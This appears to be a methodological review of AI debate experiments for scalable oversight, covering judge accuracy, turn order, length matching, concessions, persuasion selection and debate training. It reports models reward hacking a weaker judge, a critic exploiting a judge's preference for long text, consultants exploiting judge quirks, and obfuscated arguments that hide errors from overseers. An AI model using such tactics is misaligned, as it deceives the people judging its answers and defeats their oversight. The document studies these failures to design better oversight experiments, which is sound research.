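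Khan and colleagues accept that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. They write that without such evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the false answer is true, and the judge could not find out. Other subjects have other checkable evidence, such as experimental data in physics or the output of a program. But some knowledge may have none. Michael and colleagues give the example of expert intuition built up from many cases, which the expert may be unable to justify in a few short claims. A capable AI system may hold a lot of knowledge of this kind.

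### Debate with nothing hidden

Carro and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about people who have no hidden text to learn from. Their participants were right 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards, a statistically significant improvement. But they started below chance, partly by design, so participants who merely lost confidence in a false belief and then guessed would also have improved. Guessing alone could raise the score from 41.3 to 50 per cent, which is just over half of the gain. The final score is also far below the 84 and 88 per cent that judges reached in debates about hidden stories, although the questions are too different for a strict comparison.

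The remaining evidence comes from model judges. Khan and colleagues first tried debates in which GPT-4 played every role, so the judge and debaters had the same knowledge and ability. On all but one of ten sets of benchmark questions, the judge did worse after a debate than with the best simpler method, such as reasoning step by step alone. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They then had GPT-4 debate in front of Claude 2, a weaker model, and Claude 2 did no better on exam questions than when it answered directly. They suspected that Claude 2 was too weak to weigh the arguments, and noted that a judge that can see the whole problem may rely on its own knowledge and disregard the debate.

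Kenton and colleagues tested this more systematically, using 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three sets came with a text that only the debaters could read. Five covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, with nothing hidden from the judge. One paired questions with images that everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were four models of differing strength, including Gemini 1.5 Pro.

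Kenton and colleagues found that when the text was hidden from the judge, every judge model except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than unaided. But even weak judges did better reading the text themselves than relying on a debate between two stronger models.

Without a hidden text, debate still beat consultancy but mostly lost its advantage over the unaided baseline. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate than alone (p = 0.037), the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not statistically significant (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. On the image questions, debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11), but Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge because the other models could not process images. It also filled every other role, so the result provides little evidence about supervising a stronger system.

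In one of Kenton and colleagues' mathematics questions, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the judge must work out how long she will take to read 120. A judge who can do the arithmetic gets five hours without help, so a debate may add little. The researchers also paired each true answer with a random wrong one rather than the most tempting one, which probably made many questions easier. They suggest another possible reason for the weak results: developers train and test models mainly on answering questions directly, so judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task that models would do better with some extra training.

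### When the critic knows better than the judge

Results with newer models are more encouraging, under some conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and the visual logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A strong model (the proposer) wrote a solution, and a second copy of that model (the critic) said whether it agreed. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem throughout, then read their exchange and decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution with no critic present. A companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds mathematics problems.

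The scores in the table are macro-F1, the average of the judge's separate scores on correct and incorrect solutions. A judge who approved everything would score only 0.378 even if 60.8 per cent of the solutions were correct. The third column is for judges who saw the problem and the proposed solution but no further argument.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Proposer's defence | Debate |
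|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
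| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as successes because debate clearly beat the proposer's one-sided defence. In one of the five, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did just as well with the solution alone as with debate, so debate had only undone the harm of hearing from one side.

The post describes the pattern as a threshold of ability that the judge must reach before debate helps. The share of problems a judge can solve alone does not determine whether it has reached that threshold. The smaller gpt-oss model solved 59 per cent of the programming problems alone and gained almost nothing from debate on them, while Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 per cent of the logic puzzles and gained a great deal. The puzzles are much harder, so any threshold would have to differ from task to task.

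On the code and logic tasks, Elasky and colleagues found two better predictors of whether debate helped. It helped when the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the solution, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. The researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. Where debate helped, judges had done so in at least 91 per cent of these cases after a full debate. The smaller gpt-oss model had done so in 82 per cent after hearing only the proposer's defence, but in 31 per cent when there was also a critic. In all five pairings of models on these tasks, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis.

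It is also unclear how much checking even the successful judges did. The post reports that when the critic was wrong about a solution, the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) fell from 0.875 to 0.466. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains part of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably often accepting the critic's view without checking it. Such deference works well when the critic is honest and knows more than the judge, but it would be dangerous if the critic were dishonest.

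The critic in Elasky and colleagues' protocol could say what it believed, so it had no reason to be dishonest. A reader of the post objected that this made the critic part of a grading procedure rather than an opponent, and left the adversarial case untested. The same reader worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, because judges approve more solutions when they hear only from the proposer. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their protocol was not adversarial. They answered the scoring concern by reporting plain accuracy, on which debate still gained about 11 points on both logic pairings and 8 on code with the larger Qwen models.

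An experimenter who wants to use a capability gap between the debater model and human judges can check for it in a pilot. A group of people and the model would each judge, without help, whether proposed answers are right. If the model is no more accurate than the people, they can learn little from it on those questions, and a null result would not be evidence about whether debate works.

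## Setting the rules of the exchange

Once the debaters know more than the judge, the experimenter must decide who speaks first, how much each side may write, when the exchange ends and whether the judge can ask questions. Each of these rules can raise or lower the judge's accuracy by itself. If a rule always favours one side, or differs between debate and the comparison condition, the experimenter may mistake its effect for the effect of having an opponent.

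### Simultaneous or sequential turns

When debaters take turns, the second can read the first's speech before writing. The second debater can then attack specific claims, drop any point that the other side's quotations contradict and, when defending the false answer, build a story that fits the facts the honest side has quoted. If both write at the same time, each sees only the earlier rounds and neither has this advantage. But every reply then comes a round late, which can make the argument harder to follow.

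Khan and colleagues used simultaneous turns throughout, as did Carro and colleagues. After some pilots, Michael and colleagues chose simultaneous opening statements followed by sequential speeches. The simultaneous openings kept either debater from framing the question alone and forced the dishonest one to commit to a story without seeing the honest one's case. The sequential speeches were meant to keep a single thread of argument going.

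Both formats allow claims in the final round that nobody will answer, from the second speaker if the debaters take turns and from both if they speak simultaneously. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by barring new evidence from the rebuttals, which were the last speeches in their debates.

The timing of speeches can also reveal the answer, so Michael and colleagues showed the judge neither speech until both debaters had submitted theirs. Otherwise a judge could have learned to vote against the slower debater without weighing any arguments, and the researchers would have wrongly attributed the judge's accuracy to debate. Consultancy has no second speech to wait for, so a slow reply could still make the judge suspicious. Showing every speech after the same fixed delay would remove the clue in both conditions.

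Model debaters can reveal in other ways which of them has the false answer. Khan and colleagues had some models revise their arguments after reading a critique. The debater with the false answer was more likely to mention the critique in its speech, so the researchers discarded arguments that mentioned it.

### Who speaks first

Liu and colleagues report a large effect of speaking order. Their judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. In the debates without added rhetoric, which 72 people judged, the figures were 75 and 32 per cent.

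However, the order never changed within a story. The true side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so any comparison of the two speaking orders also compares two different pairs of stories. The table gives accuracy for each story among the judges who explained their verdicts. The last column shows how readers of the mystery website, who had the whole story but no debate, divided their guilty votes between the culprit and the rival suspect.

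| Story | Side that spoke first | Judges who chose the culprit | Readers' guilty votes that went to the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | True | 72% | 84% |
| Diamond necklace | True | 66% | 53% |
| Leprechaun's trophy | False | 51% | 86% |
| Missing briefcase | False | 29% | 58% |

Suppose that accuracy on a story would be *q* if order made no difference, and that the true side gains *d* points by speaking first and loses *d* by speaking second. The difference between the two pairs of stories is then

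(average *q* of the first pair − average *q* of the second pair) + 2*d*.

The measured difference of 22 points could mean that the stories were equally hard and *d* is 11, or that order had no effect and the first pair was 22 points easier. Liu and colleagues write that balancing the order across stories avoids this problem. With many stories and random assignment it mostly would, but with only four stories, random assignment would put the two easiest in the truth-first pair one time in six.

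Some evidence suggests that the effect is partly real. The website's readers found the two pairs about equally hard, with the culprit receiving an average of 68 per cent of the votes in the first pair and 72 per cent in the second. The six language models that judged the debates without added rhetoric gave 5 correct verdicts out of 12 on the first pair and 8 out of 12 on the second. Neither comparison is conclusive, because a story that is easy to solve when read in full may be hard to solve from the clues in a debate, and models may respond to order differently from people.

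Judges also chose the side with the added rhetoric 67 per cent of the time when it spoke first and 50 per cent when it spoke second. This comparison has the same weakness, because the first speaker in each story always accused the same suspect.

Counterbalancing the speaking order within each question solves this problem. If half of a story's judges see the true side speak first and the other half see it speak second, the difference in accuracy between the halves is (*q* + *d*) − (*q* − *d*) = 2*d*. The difficulty of the story cancels out, and the average of the two halves is *q*. Order may still sway judges, but the experimenter can measure by how much, and the overall accuracy no longer depends on which stories got which order.

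With simultaneous turns, the experimenter can easily change which side goes first by swapping the speeches within each round, without changing a word. Carro and colleagues did this for all 100 of their pairs of statements, producing 200 debates. With sequential turns, the second speech answers the first, so the speeches wouldn't make sense if swapped. The debaters have to repeat the debate with the other side opening.

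Experimenters can't assume that the first speaker always benefits. Carro and colleagues avoided sequential turns because their earlier research had found that judges may favour the second speaker. That finding may be compatible with the first-speaker advantage that Liu and colleagues found. In Liu and colleagues' debates, a model wrote both sides' speeches from a plan fixed in advance, and each rebuttal answered the opponent's planned claim, not its actual wording. The second speaker therefore gained nothing from seeing the first speech, and any effect of order must have come from how people read the debate. When the second speaker can write a real reply, the advantage of replying may outweigh the benefit of going first.

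Speaking order is also separate from the answers' order on the screen and from labels such as A and B. Khan and colleagues randomised the answers' positions for their human judges and found little bias towards either position in debates. The bias was larger when people answered without help, so the unaided baseline needs the same randomisation. Model judges were more sensitive to position. They judged each debate twice, with the positions swapped the second time, and GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98 per cent confident even when the swap reversed its verdict.

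### Matching the length

If each debater may write as much as a consultant, a debate contains twice as much text as a consultancy. Judges might then do better with debate because they read more evidence. To prevent this, Khan and colleagues limited each debater to 150 words per round and each consultant to 300, so three rounds came to at most 900 words in either condition. Michael and colleagues also doubled the consultant's limits on both the speech and the quotations in it.

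Khan and colleagues did not match the lengths of debates and consultancies in their first few rounds of trials. Debate still beat consultancy when they first matched them, in a trial with 16 questions and 318 judgements, so the extra text had not been the only reason for debate's advantage. They had also tried arguments of 80 to 110 words and of 300 to 350 words on human judges. Judges of static debates scored between 86 and 92 per cent in all the trials with GPT-4 models, so any effect of length on people was probably small.

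Length had more influence when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. It favoured debaters who wrote 200 or 300 words over those who wrote 100. Experimenters therefore need to match speech length between the two sides of a debate as well as between the two conditions. Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100 words and rejected speeches shorter than 70 or longer than 150.

Debates and consultancies can differ in length even when they have the same character limit per round. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human debaters together used an average of 1,319 of their 1,500 characters per round, while consultants used 1,004. But debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. The researchers describe debates as 68 per cent as long as consultancies, which is the ratio of rounds. Multiplying the averages gives about 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy, or roughly 90 per cent.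 Debates were shorter by either measure, so extra text can't explain why their judges were more accurate.

If debates and consultancies have the same total length, an honest debater has half as much space as an honest consultant and must use some of it to answer the opponent. The experiment then tests whether a judge with fixed reading time does better with two sides than with one. This is a sensible question if human attention is the scarce resource, but the experiment may underestimate what debaters could achieve with more space.

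A pilot is the best way to set the length limit. Michael and colleagues found that debaters did not always use the extra space that longer limits gave them, and that shorter limits sometimes left too little room for a coherent argument. Carro and colleagues chose 100 words per turn to keep their online judges' attention, so a whole debate was at most 600 words long.

### How many rounds, and who stops

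Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop, and some judges stopped too soon. A quarter of the wrong verdicts in human debates came after a single round, compared with 8 per cent of those in consultancies. At that point the debaters had written only their opening statements, so neither had answered the other. In another 8 per cent of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge changed sides and stopped at once, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's new reasoning. Judges stopped early even though the penalty for an extra round was small.

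These percentages do not show that stopping early caused the mistakes, because the researchers do not report how many correct verdicts came after one round. Judges were wrong in about 24 of the 154 human debates, and about six of those errors came after one round. If 20 debates in all had ended that early, their error rate would be 30 per cent, compared with 16 per cent overall. If 60 had, it would be 10 per cent, and stopping early would look like a sign of an easy question.

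The same problem affects comparisons of short and long debates when judges choose the length. Judges tend to stop when they feel sure and continue when a question is hard, so long debates could have lower accuracy even if every extra round helped.

Khan and colleagues avoided this by fixing the number of rounds at three. They considered this the minimum for a real exchange, because debaters can make their case in round one, criticise the opponent in round two and defend themselves in round three. But 44 per cent of the 16 judges who answered their survey said more rounds would be useful.

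The number of rounds can also change the size of debate's advantage. Khan and colleagues ran tests of up to six rounds with model judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate at judging debates after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate. Accuracy in consultancy rose with more rounds, perhaps because repeated questioning made the judge less inclined to go along with the consultant. With the same models and questions, an experiment with two rounds could therefore find a larger benefit from debate than one with six.

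Fixed rounds suit a comparison between conditions, especially if judges record a probability after each round. The experimenter can then see how accuracy changes during the debate without letting judges decide which debates are long. To study how people would use debate in practice, the experimenter can let the judge end the debate at any point after two rounds. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the opening statements and after any change of side.

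### Questions from the judge

In principle, a judge who can ask questions can direct the debate to whatever is still unclear. In early pilots, Michael and colleagues did not let judges ask questions, and debates continued until both debaters agreed to stop. Judges remained confused about basic points, debaters repeated themselves, and honest debaters often ended the debate too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been. But the final design also changed who decided when to stop, so the lack of questions may not have caused all of these problems.

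Khan and colleagues compared debates with and without questions from the judge more directly, and found that human judges did equally well in both. In the interactive version, judges could ask questions after each of the first two rounds. The study collected 953 human judgements across four conditions, or about 240 in each. That gives a margin of error on the difference of about 6 points either way, and the true margin is wider because many judgements concerned the same 47 questions. Asking questions could therefore still have a modest benefit. Model judges did slightly worse with interactive debates, in which GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions.

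The consultancy conditions do not isolate the effect of questions. A consultant who faces no questions just gives a series of speeches, so for static consultancy the researchers had GPT-4-Turbo question the consultant and then showed the finished transcript to a human judge. In interactive consultancy, the human judge asked the questions. Comparing these two conditions shows whether it matters who asks. Static debate had no questions, so it differs from static consultancy in both the number of advisers and the presence of a questioner.

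A cleaner test would have one judge question the debaters and a second judge read the resulting transcript. Both would see the same arguments, but only the first would have chosen the questions. The experimenter would have to remove any remarks that reveal the first judge's opinion. When Khan and colleagues used the transcripts of Michael and colleagues to train a model judge, they deleted each human judge's final message because the judges had often written which answer they were leaning towards.

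Static debates are cheaper, and any number of judges can read the same one, which makes it easier to separate differences between judges from differences between debates. However, judges may skim. Liu and colleagues showed one speech at a time and made judges wait a minimum time before moving on. They also excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words per minute.

### A checklist for the format

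- Randomise which debater defends the true answer. For each question, have the true side speak first for half of the judges. Randomise the labels and screen positions of the answers separately, including in the unaided baseline.
- Match the number of rounds, the total words per round, the space for quotations and the opportunity to ask questions across conditions. Match the length of the two sides within each debate.
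- Log the actual length of every speech and quotation, how long each speech took to write, when the judge saw it and how long they spent on it. Record every question, the judge's probabilities after each round, and who ended the exchange and when, for correct verdicts as well as wrong ones.

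## Making the wrong side argue well

Even under fair rules, judges may find the truth only because the debater with the false answer argues badly. This is the most serious reason to doubt a positive result, because debate is meant to protect people from systems that could deceive them skillfully. An experimenter therefore needs evidence that the false side argued about as persuasively as it could.

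### When the false side concedes

Developers train most language models to be helpful and honest, so a model may resist defending an answer it can see is wrong. It may admit that its opponent is right or volunteer evidence against its own case. If a model conceded every time it had to defend the false answer, judges would score close to 100 per cent. That score would show that people can recognise a concession, but not how well they judge a debater who is trying to win.

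Occasional concessions also inflate measured accuracy. Let *c* be the share of debates in which the false side concedes, and *a* be judges' accuracy in the rest. If judges always believe a concession, the measured accuracy is *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*. Suppose the false side concedes in 40 per cent of debates and judges can only guess in the others. They will score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70 per cent, and debate will seem to work.

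Experimenters can easily cause concessions by accident. When Khan and colleagues reworded a small part of their consultant's prompt, concessions appeared on an extra 3 per cent of the questions. Concessions also became more common when a second model criticised each draft, because the false side could not always do what the critic asked. Repeating the assigned answer and telling the debater not to concede helped on the QuALITY stories, but no prompt change solved the problem on exam and algebra questions. The researchers thought that models without honesty training would debate better on those questions.

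Deleting the conceded debates afterwards is a poor fix, because debaters probably concede most often when the false answer is hardest to defend. The remaining questions would then be harder than the set the experimenter chose. It is better to run a pilot, count the concessions in every condition, and change the model or the questions until concessions are rare.

Experimenters should also avoid choosing prompts by judge accuracy, because a prompt that makes the false side concede raises accuracy and would look like an improvement. Khan and colleagues recommend choosing the prompt that gives the debater the highest win rate across the true and false sides, since a debater who concedes loses.

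A weak liar can make the comparison condition look good too. Michael and colleagues found that judges who had GPT-4 as their only adviser were right 87 per cent of the time when it argued for the false answer and 74 per cent when it argued for the true one. Dishonest human consultants, by contrast, fooled their judges 40 per cent of the time. They suggest that a judge who catches GPT-4 in a clumsy lie can infer the answer, whereas an honest adviser never gives such a clear signal. GPT-4's poor lying is probably part of the reason its consultancies scored as well as its debates.

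### Giving both sides a reason to win

One remedy is to recruit people who are good at arguing for positions they do not hold. The 19 participants in the study by Michael and colleagues included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The researchers ranked everyone on separate leaderboards for judging, defending true answers and defending false answers. With a single leaderboard for debaters, a participant could have put little effort into false answers and made up the loss on true ones. An experimenter could also pay the same bonus for each win, whichever side the debater defended.

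Skilled people are still an imperfect substitute for a capable deceiver. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up too easily. Human debates are also slow to collect. The project took nearly a year from first pilots to final results.

Khan and colleagues recommend giving both model debaters the same prompt, apart from the assigned answer. Telling a model that its answer is false, or that it should deceive the judge, makes it more likely to concede. Different prompts may also produce differences in style that reveal which debater is lying. In real use, nobody would know which debater should get which prompt.

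Even when both debaters get identical prompts, one who has read the story can tell which answer is true, so a model assigned the wrong answer may still argue less forcefully. This is less likely if the wrong answer is tempting, but an answer that fooled hurried readers may still be hard to defend against an opponent who knows the story.

### Selecting and rating persuasive arguments

Best-of-N sampling makes a model more persuasive without further training. In the main experiment by Khan and colleagues, each debater wrote 16 versions of every speech. GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, read each version next to a stock reply asserting that the other answer was better. It then estimated how likely a judge was to choose that debater's answer, and the version with the highest estimate went into the debate.

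The false side's 16 versions varied more in persuasiveness than the true side's, so selection had more bad arguments to remove. This makes selection useful when the model writes weak arguments for the false side. Writing 32 versions instead of 16 brought no further gain, although the researchers also made the sampling more random when they increased the number. Selection can only choose among arguments the model already produces, and because it uses a stock reply, it doesn't reward arguments for anticipating what a real opponent would say.

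An experimenter can check whether selection has worked by measuring how often a debater wins. Debaters have to swap sides because some answers are easier to defend than others. Suppose two debaters are equally skilled and the true answer wins 80 per cent of the time. A debater who always defended the true answer would win 80 per cent of debates and look much stronger. If they debate each question twice and swap answers the second time, each wins (80 + 20)/2 = 50 per cent.

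Khan and colleagues turned these win rates into Elo ratings, a system from chess that places all the players on one scale. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A computer searches for the set of ratings whose predictions come closest to the actual win rates. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of −60. The gap is 201 points, so GPT-4-Turbo should win 1/(1 + 10^(−201/400)), or about 76 per cent, of their debates. Only the gap matters, because the zero point is arbitrary (here, the rating of Claude 2.1 without any selection).

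A rating also depends on who is judging, and these ratings came from model judges. Khan and colleagues later showed people debates by two weaker debaters, GPT-3.5-Turbo, rated −60, and a version of Claude 2.1, rated 79. The 139-point gap implies that Claude would win 69 per cent of debates between them, yet the results with human judges were very similar for both. The researchers concluded that people and models find different things persuasive. A study with human judges should therefore check at least some of its ratings against human verdicts.

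### Whether better debaters help the judge

Each debater can have one rating for defending true answers, T, and another for defending false ones, F. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the judge's expected accuracy is 1/(1 + 10^(−(T − F)/400)). A 200-point advantage for the true side gives 76 per cent accuracy, and a 350-point advantage gives 88 per cent. Because accuracy depends only on the difference between T and F, it rises with debater skill only if skill raises T more than F.

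Khan and colleagues rated 20 debaters in a tournament on 291 questions, then had each one debate a copy of itself on 400 others. With all three judge models, debaters with higher ratings gained more from having the true answer, and their judges were more accurate. Human judges were also less accurate with the two weaker debaters than with GPT-4 models, but the weaker debaters argued over different questions, which may have been harder.

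More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made judges less accurate. Let *h* be how often judges accept a consultant with the true answer, and *d* how often they accept one with the false answer. The consultant's win rate is (*h* + *d*)/2 and the judge's accuracy is (*h* + 1 − *d*)/2. If, for example, *h* rises from 90 to 95 per cent and *d* rises from 40 to 65 per cent, the consultant's win rate rises from 65 to 80 per cent, but the judge's accuracy falls from 75 to 65 per cent. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models already argued well for true answers, so selection mostly improved their arguments for false ones.

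Both trends call for caution. A consultant who always wins leaves the judge at exactly 50 per cent accuracy, so accuracy must eventually fall as the win rate approaches 100 per cent. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* notes that the GPT-4-Turbo judge was unusually trusting and agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90 per cent of the time. It also calls the debate trend ambiguous among the strongest debaters. Models have improved greatly since then, and these results cannot show whether the trend continues at their level.

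### Mistakes on the honest side

Poor arguments for the true answer make debate look worse than it is. Michael et al. and Khan et al. each read the debates their human judges got wrong and recorded the causes. The table gives the share of wrong verdicts in which they found each cause, and one verdict can have several.

| Problem | Human debaters | Model debaters |
|---|---|---|
| True side used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
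| True side did not properly answer its opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Judge missed or misread something clear | 38% | 25% |
| Debate was hard to follow | 4% | 9% |

Model debaters often missed a passage that would have settled the question, or repeated a quotation instead of finding a new one. In 8 per cent of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it. At least one of these debaters made the false claim deliberately, believing it would help.

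These figures give a rough limit on how much accuracy could have risen with better honest debaters. Judges were wrong in 16 per cent of human debates, and 46 per cent of 16 is about 7 points. They were wrong in 12 per cent of model debates, and 67 per cent of 12 is about 8 points. The real gains would probably be smaller, since some of these debates had other problems.

However, the researchers examined only the debates that the honest side lost. When a dishonest debater misses a good argument, the judge usually gets the answer right, so the debate is left out of the analysis. Michael and colleagues explain that such mistakes are hard to find anyway, because someone has to invent a better dishonest strategy and guess whether it would have worked. The error analyses therefore show how accuracy could have been higher, but not how much better liars would have lowered it.

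An experimenter could test whether the measured accuracy was too low or too high by replaying a sample of debates with a stronger debater on the losing side and new judges. The sample should include debates lost by the side defending the true answer and debates lost by the side defending the false one. If the stronger debaters win many debates for true answers but few for false ones, the original accuracy was probably too low. If they win more for false answers than for true ones, it was probably too high.

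### Adding rhetoric to either side

Liu and colleagues changed only how a debater argued, rather than making it better at everything. They used four kinds of rhetoric: anchoring on an early claim, fallacious reasoning, professional-sounding jargon and extra length. For each of four detective stories, they made one plain debate and 16 with added rhetoric, for a total of 68. In each story, each kind of rhetoric appeared twice on the side accusing the culprit and twice on the side accusing the innocent suspect.

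On average, the rhetoric shifted the 369 participants' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four kinds of rhetoric ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. Because only about 75 people saw each kind, no single estimate was statistically significant, and the study cannot show which kind is most effective.

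Having the true side use the rhetoric in some debates and the false side use it in others separates how much it persuades people from how much it confuses them. If only the false side used it, a drop in accuracy could mean either that the rhetoric was persuasive or that it made the whole debate confusing. Let *b* be accuracy in plain debates, *s* the pull towards the side using the rhetoric, and *m* the loss from confusion. Accuracy is then *b* + *s* − *m* when the true side uses the rhetoric, and *b* − *s* − *m* when the false side does. Half the difference between these is *s*, and their average is *b* − *m*.

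By this reasoning, there is little sign of confusion. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that judges were right between 51 and 52 per cent of the time with and without the added rhetoric. The rhetoric changed verdicts but left overall accuracy about the same because the experimenters added it to the true side as often as to the false side, whereas a debater trained to win would use it whenever it helped.

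The reported average shift of 8.6 points also hides a difference between the speakers. People chose the first speaker 66.9 per cent of the time when that speaker used the rhetoric and 49.7 per cent when the second speaker used it, and the reported shift is half that gap. In plain debates, they chose the first speaker 70.8 per cent of the time. Compared with those debates, the rhetoric did not help the first speaker but raised the second speaker's share by about 21 points. Few people judged the plain debates, so this difference between the speakers is uncertain.

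Liu and colleagues added rhetoric to one side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out a fallacy or translated the jargon, which a debate opponent is supposed to do. A responsive opponent might have reduced the effect. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so people may have responded to that reason and not just to length.

The estimate also depends on how Liu and colleagues selected the debates. Six language models judged each debate with added rhetoric. They kept the debate only if at least one model switched towards the side with the rhetoric and none switched away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The human result therefore applies to debates that had already swayed a model, and the average effect of these kinds of rhetoric is probably smaller than 8.6 points.

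This screening could not have produced the human result by chance alone. If the models had switched at random, the debates that passed would have been no more persuasive to people than those that failed. Screening makes sense for studying what a debater could gain by optimising against a judge, because training also keeps whatever persuades the judge. To estimate the typical effect, an experimenter would also have to show people a random sample of unscreened debates.

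### What training adds

Training can teach a debater strategies that would almost never appear among 16 attempts. In an early success from 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model to debate QuALITY stories in front of a GPT-4-Turbo judge trained on human verdicts. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 per cent, and judge accuracy rose by 4 points. A model trained as a consultant also became more convincing, but its judge became no more accurate.

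The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before training. The consultant seemed to quote less, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. The debaters' win rates were also almost the same with a different judge model (a correlation of 0.98), while the consultants' were much less consistent (0.51). This suggests the consultant had learned to exploit peculiarities of its own judge. But the judge was just as accurate when debaters had only one turn and could not answer each other. The benefit of debate seems to have come from hearing evidence for both sides, so the experiment offers little support for the idea that debaters expose each other's lies.

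A more recent experiment tested whether debate prevents a model from learning to fool its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether it was correct. In the debate version, the model also played a critic that received more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution.

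Without the critic, the model's reward kept rising while its solutions became less accurate. Adding the critic raised peak accuracy slightly, from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, and accuracy stayed there. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that model and the one without a critic. The stability matters more than the small gain, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

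The critic is the dishonest side whenever the solution is correct. In preliminary runs, its critiques became much longer, though nobody had instructed it to use length this way, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left less room for useful explanation. Best-of-N may not reveal such strategies. According to Kenton and colleagues, Gould and colleagues (2026) used best-of-N as a substitute for training and found that having a critic helped, but that optimising the critic added little.

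Neither training experiment tested its debaters on people. An experimenter could save copies of a debater at several stages of training and show debates by each copy to new human judges. If later copies win more often against earlier ones but the judges' accuracy falls, the debater has learned to exploit its judges.

### Arguments that nobody can pin down

Some dishonest strategies may work even against an excellent honest debater. As Michael and colleagues recount, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people in 2020, mostly about simple physics questions with counterintuitive answers. They found that a dishonest debater could make an argument with so many steps that neither debater could confidently say which one was wrong, even though both knew the conclusion was false. Barnes called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

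Irving and colleagues proposed narrowing a dispute until the judge can check a single claim, but an error that the honest debater can't locate undermines this method. In their example about counting primes, Bob can always tell which half of Alice's count is wrong, so he can lead the judge to a single false claim. Suppose instead that Alice's argument has 128 steps, one of them wrong, and Bob doesn't know which. To narrow the argument to the wrong step, he must choose the faulty half seven times in a row. If he guesses, he has a 1 in 128 chance of succeeding. Otherwise, the judge checks a sound step and sides with Alice.

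Bob could object that such a long argument probably contains a mistake. But a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument of that length, so the objection does not help the judge tell flawed arguments from correct ones.

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates, but reading-comprehension debates are a weak test for them. The honest debater can often refute a false claim by quoting the story, and a speech of 100 or 150 words is too short for an argument with dozens of steps. Building an obfuscated argument also takes practice. A debater in a short experiment usually argues a question once, with no chance to refine a strategy that almost worked, while a model in training can make thousands of attempts.

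An experimenter looking for the problem needs questions that depend on long chains of reasoning, and dishonest debaters with the time and incentive to try several approaches. After each debate, the experimenter can privately ask the honest debater whether the opponent's argument was wrong and, if so, where. If honest debaters often know that an argument is wrong but cannot locate the error, that is a warning sign, even if the judges still choose the right answers.

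## Choosing what to compare debate with

Debate helps only if judges do better with it than with some alternative, and comparing it with each alternative tests a different claim. Even if both sides argue well and judges reach the true answer in 88 per cent of debates, debate may have contributed little, because the judges might have done as well with a few quotations or a single adviser.

| Debate compared with | What a higher score for debate would show |
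|---|---|
| Judges with no help | The debaters gave judges something useful, which may only have been evidence |
| The same evidence without arguments | The arguments themselves helped |
| One adviser with a randomly assigned answer | Hearing an opponent helped judges deal with an adviser who may be lying |
| Two advisers who cannot see each other's case | Replying to the other side helped |
| Accepting whatever answer the model prefers | Supervising the model was better than trusting it |
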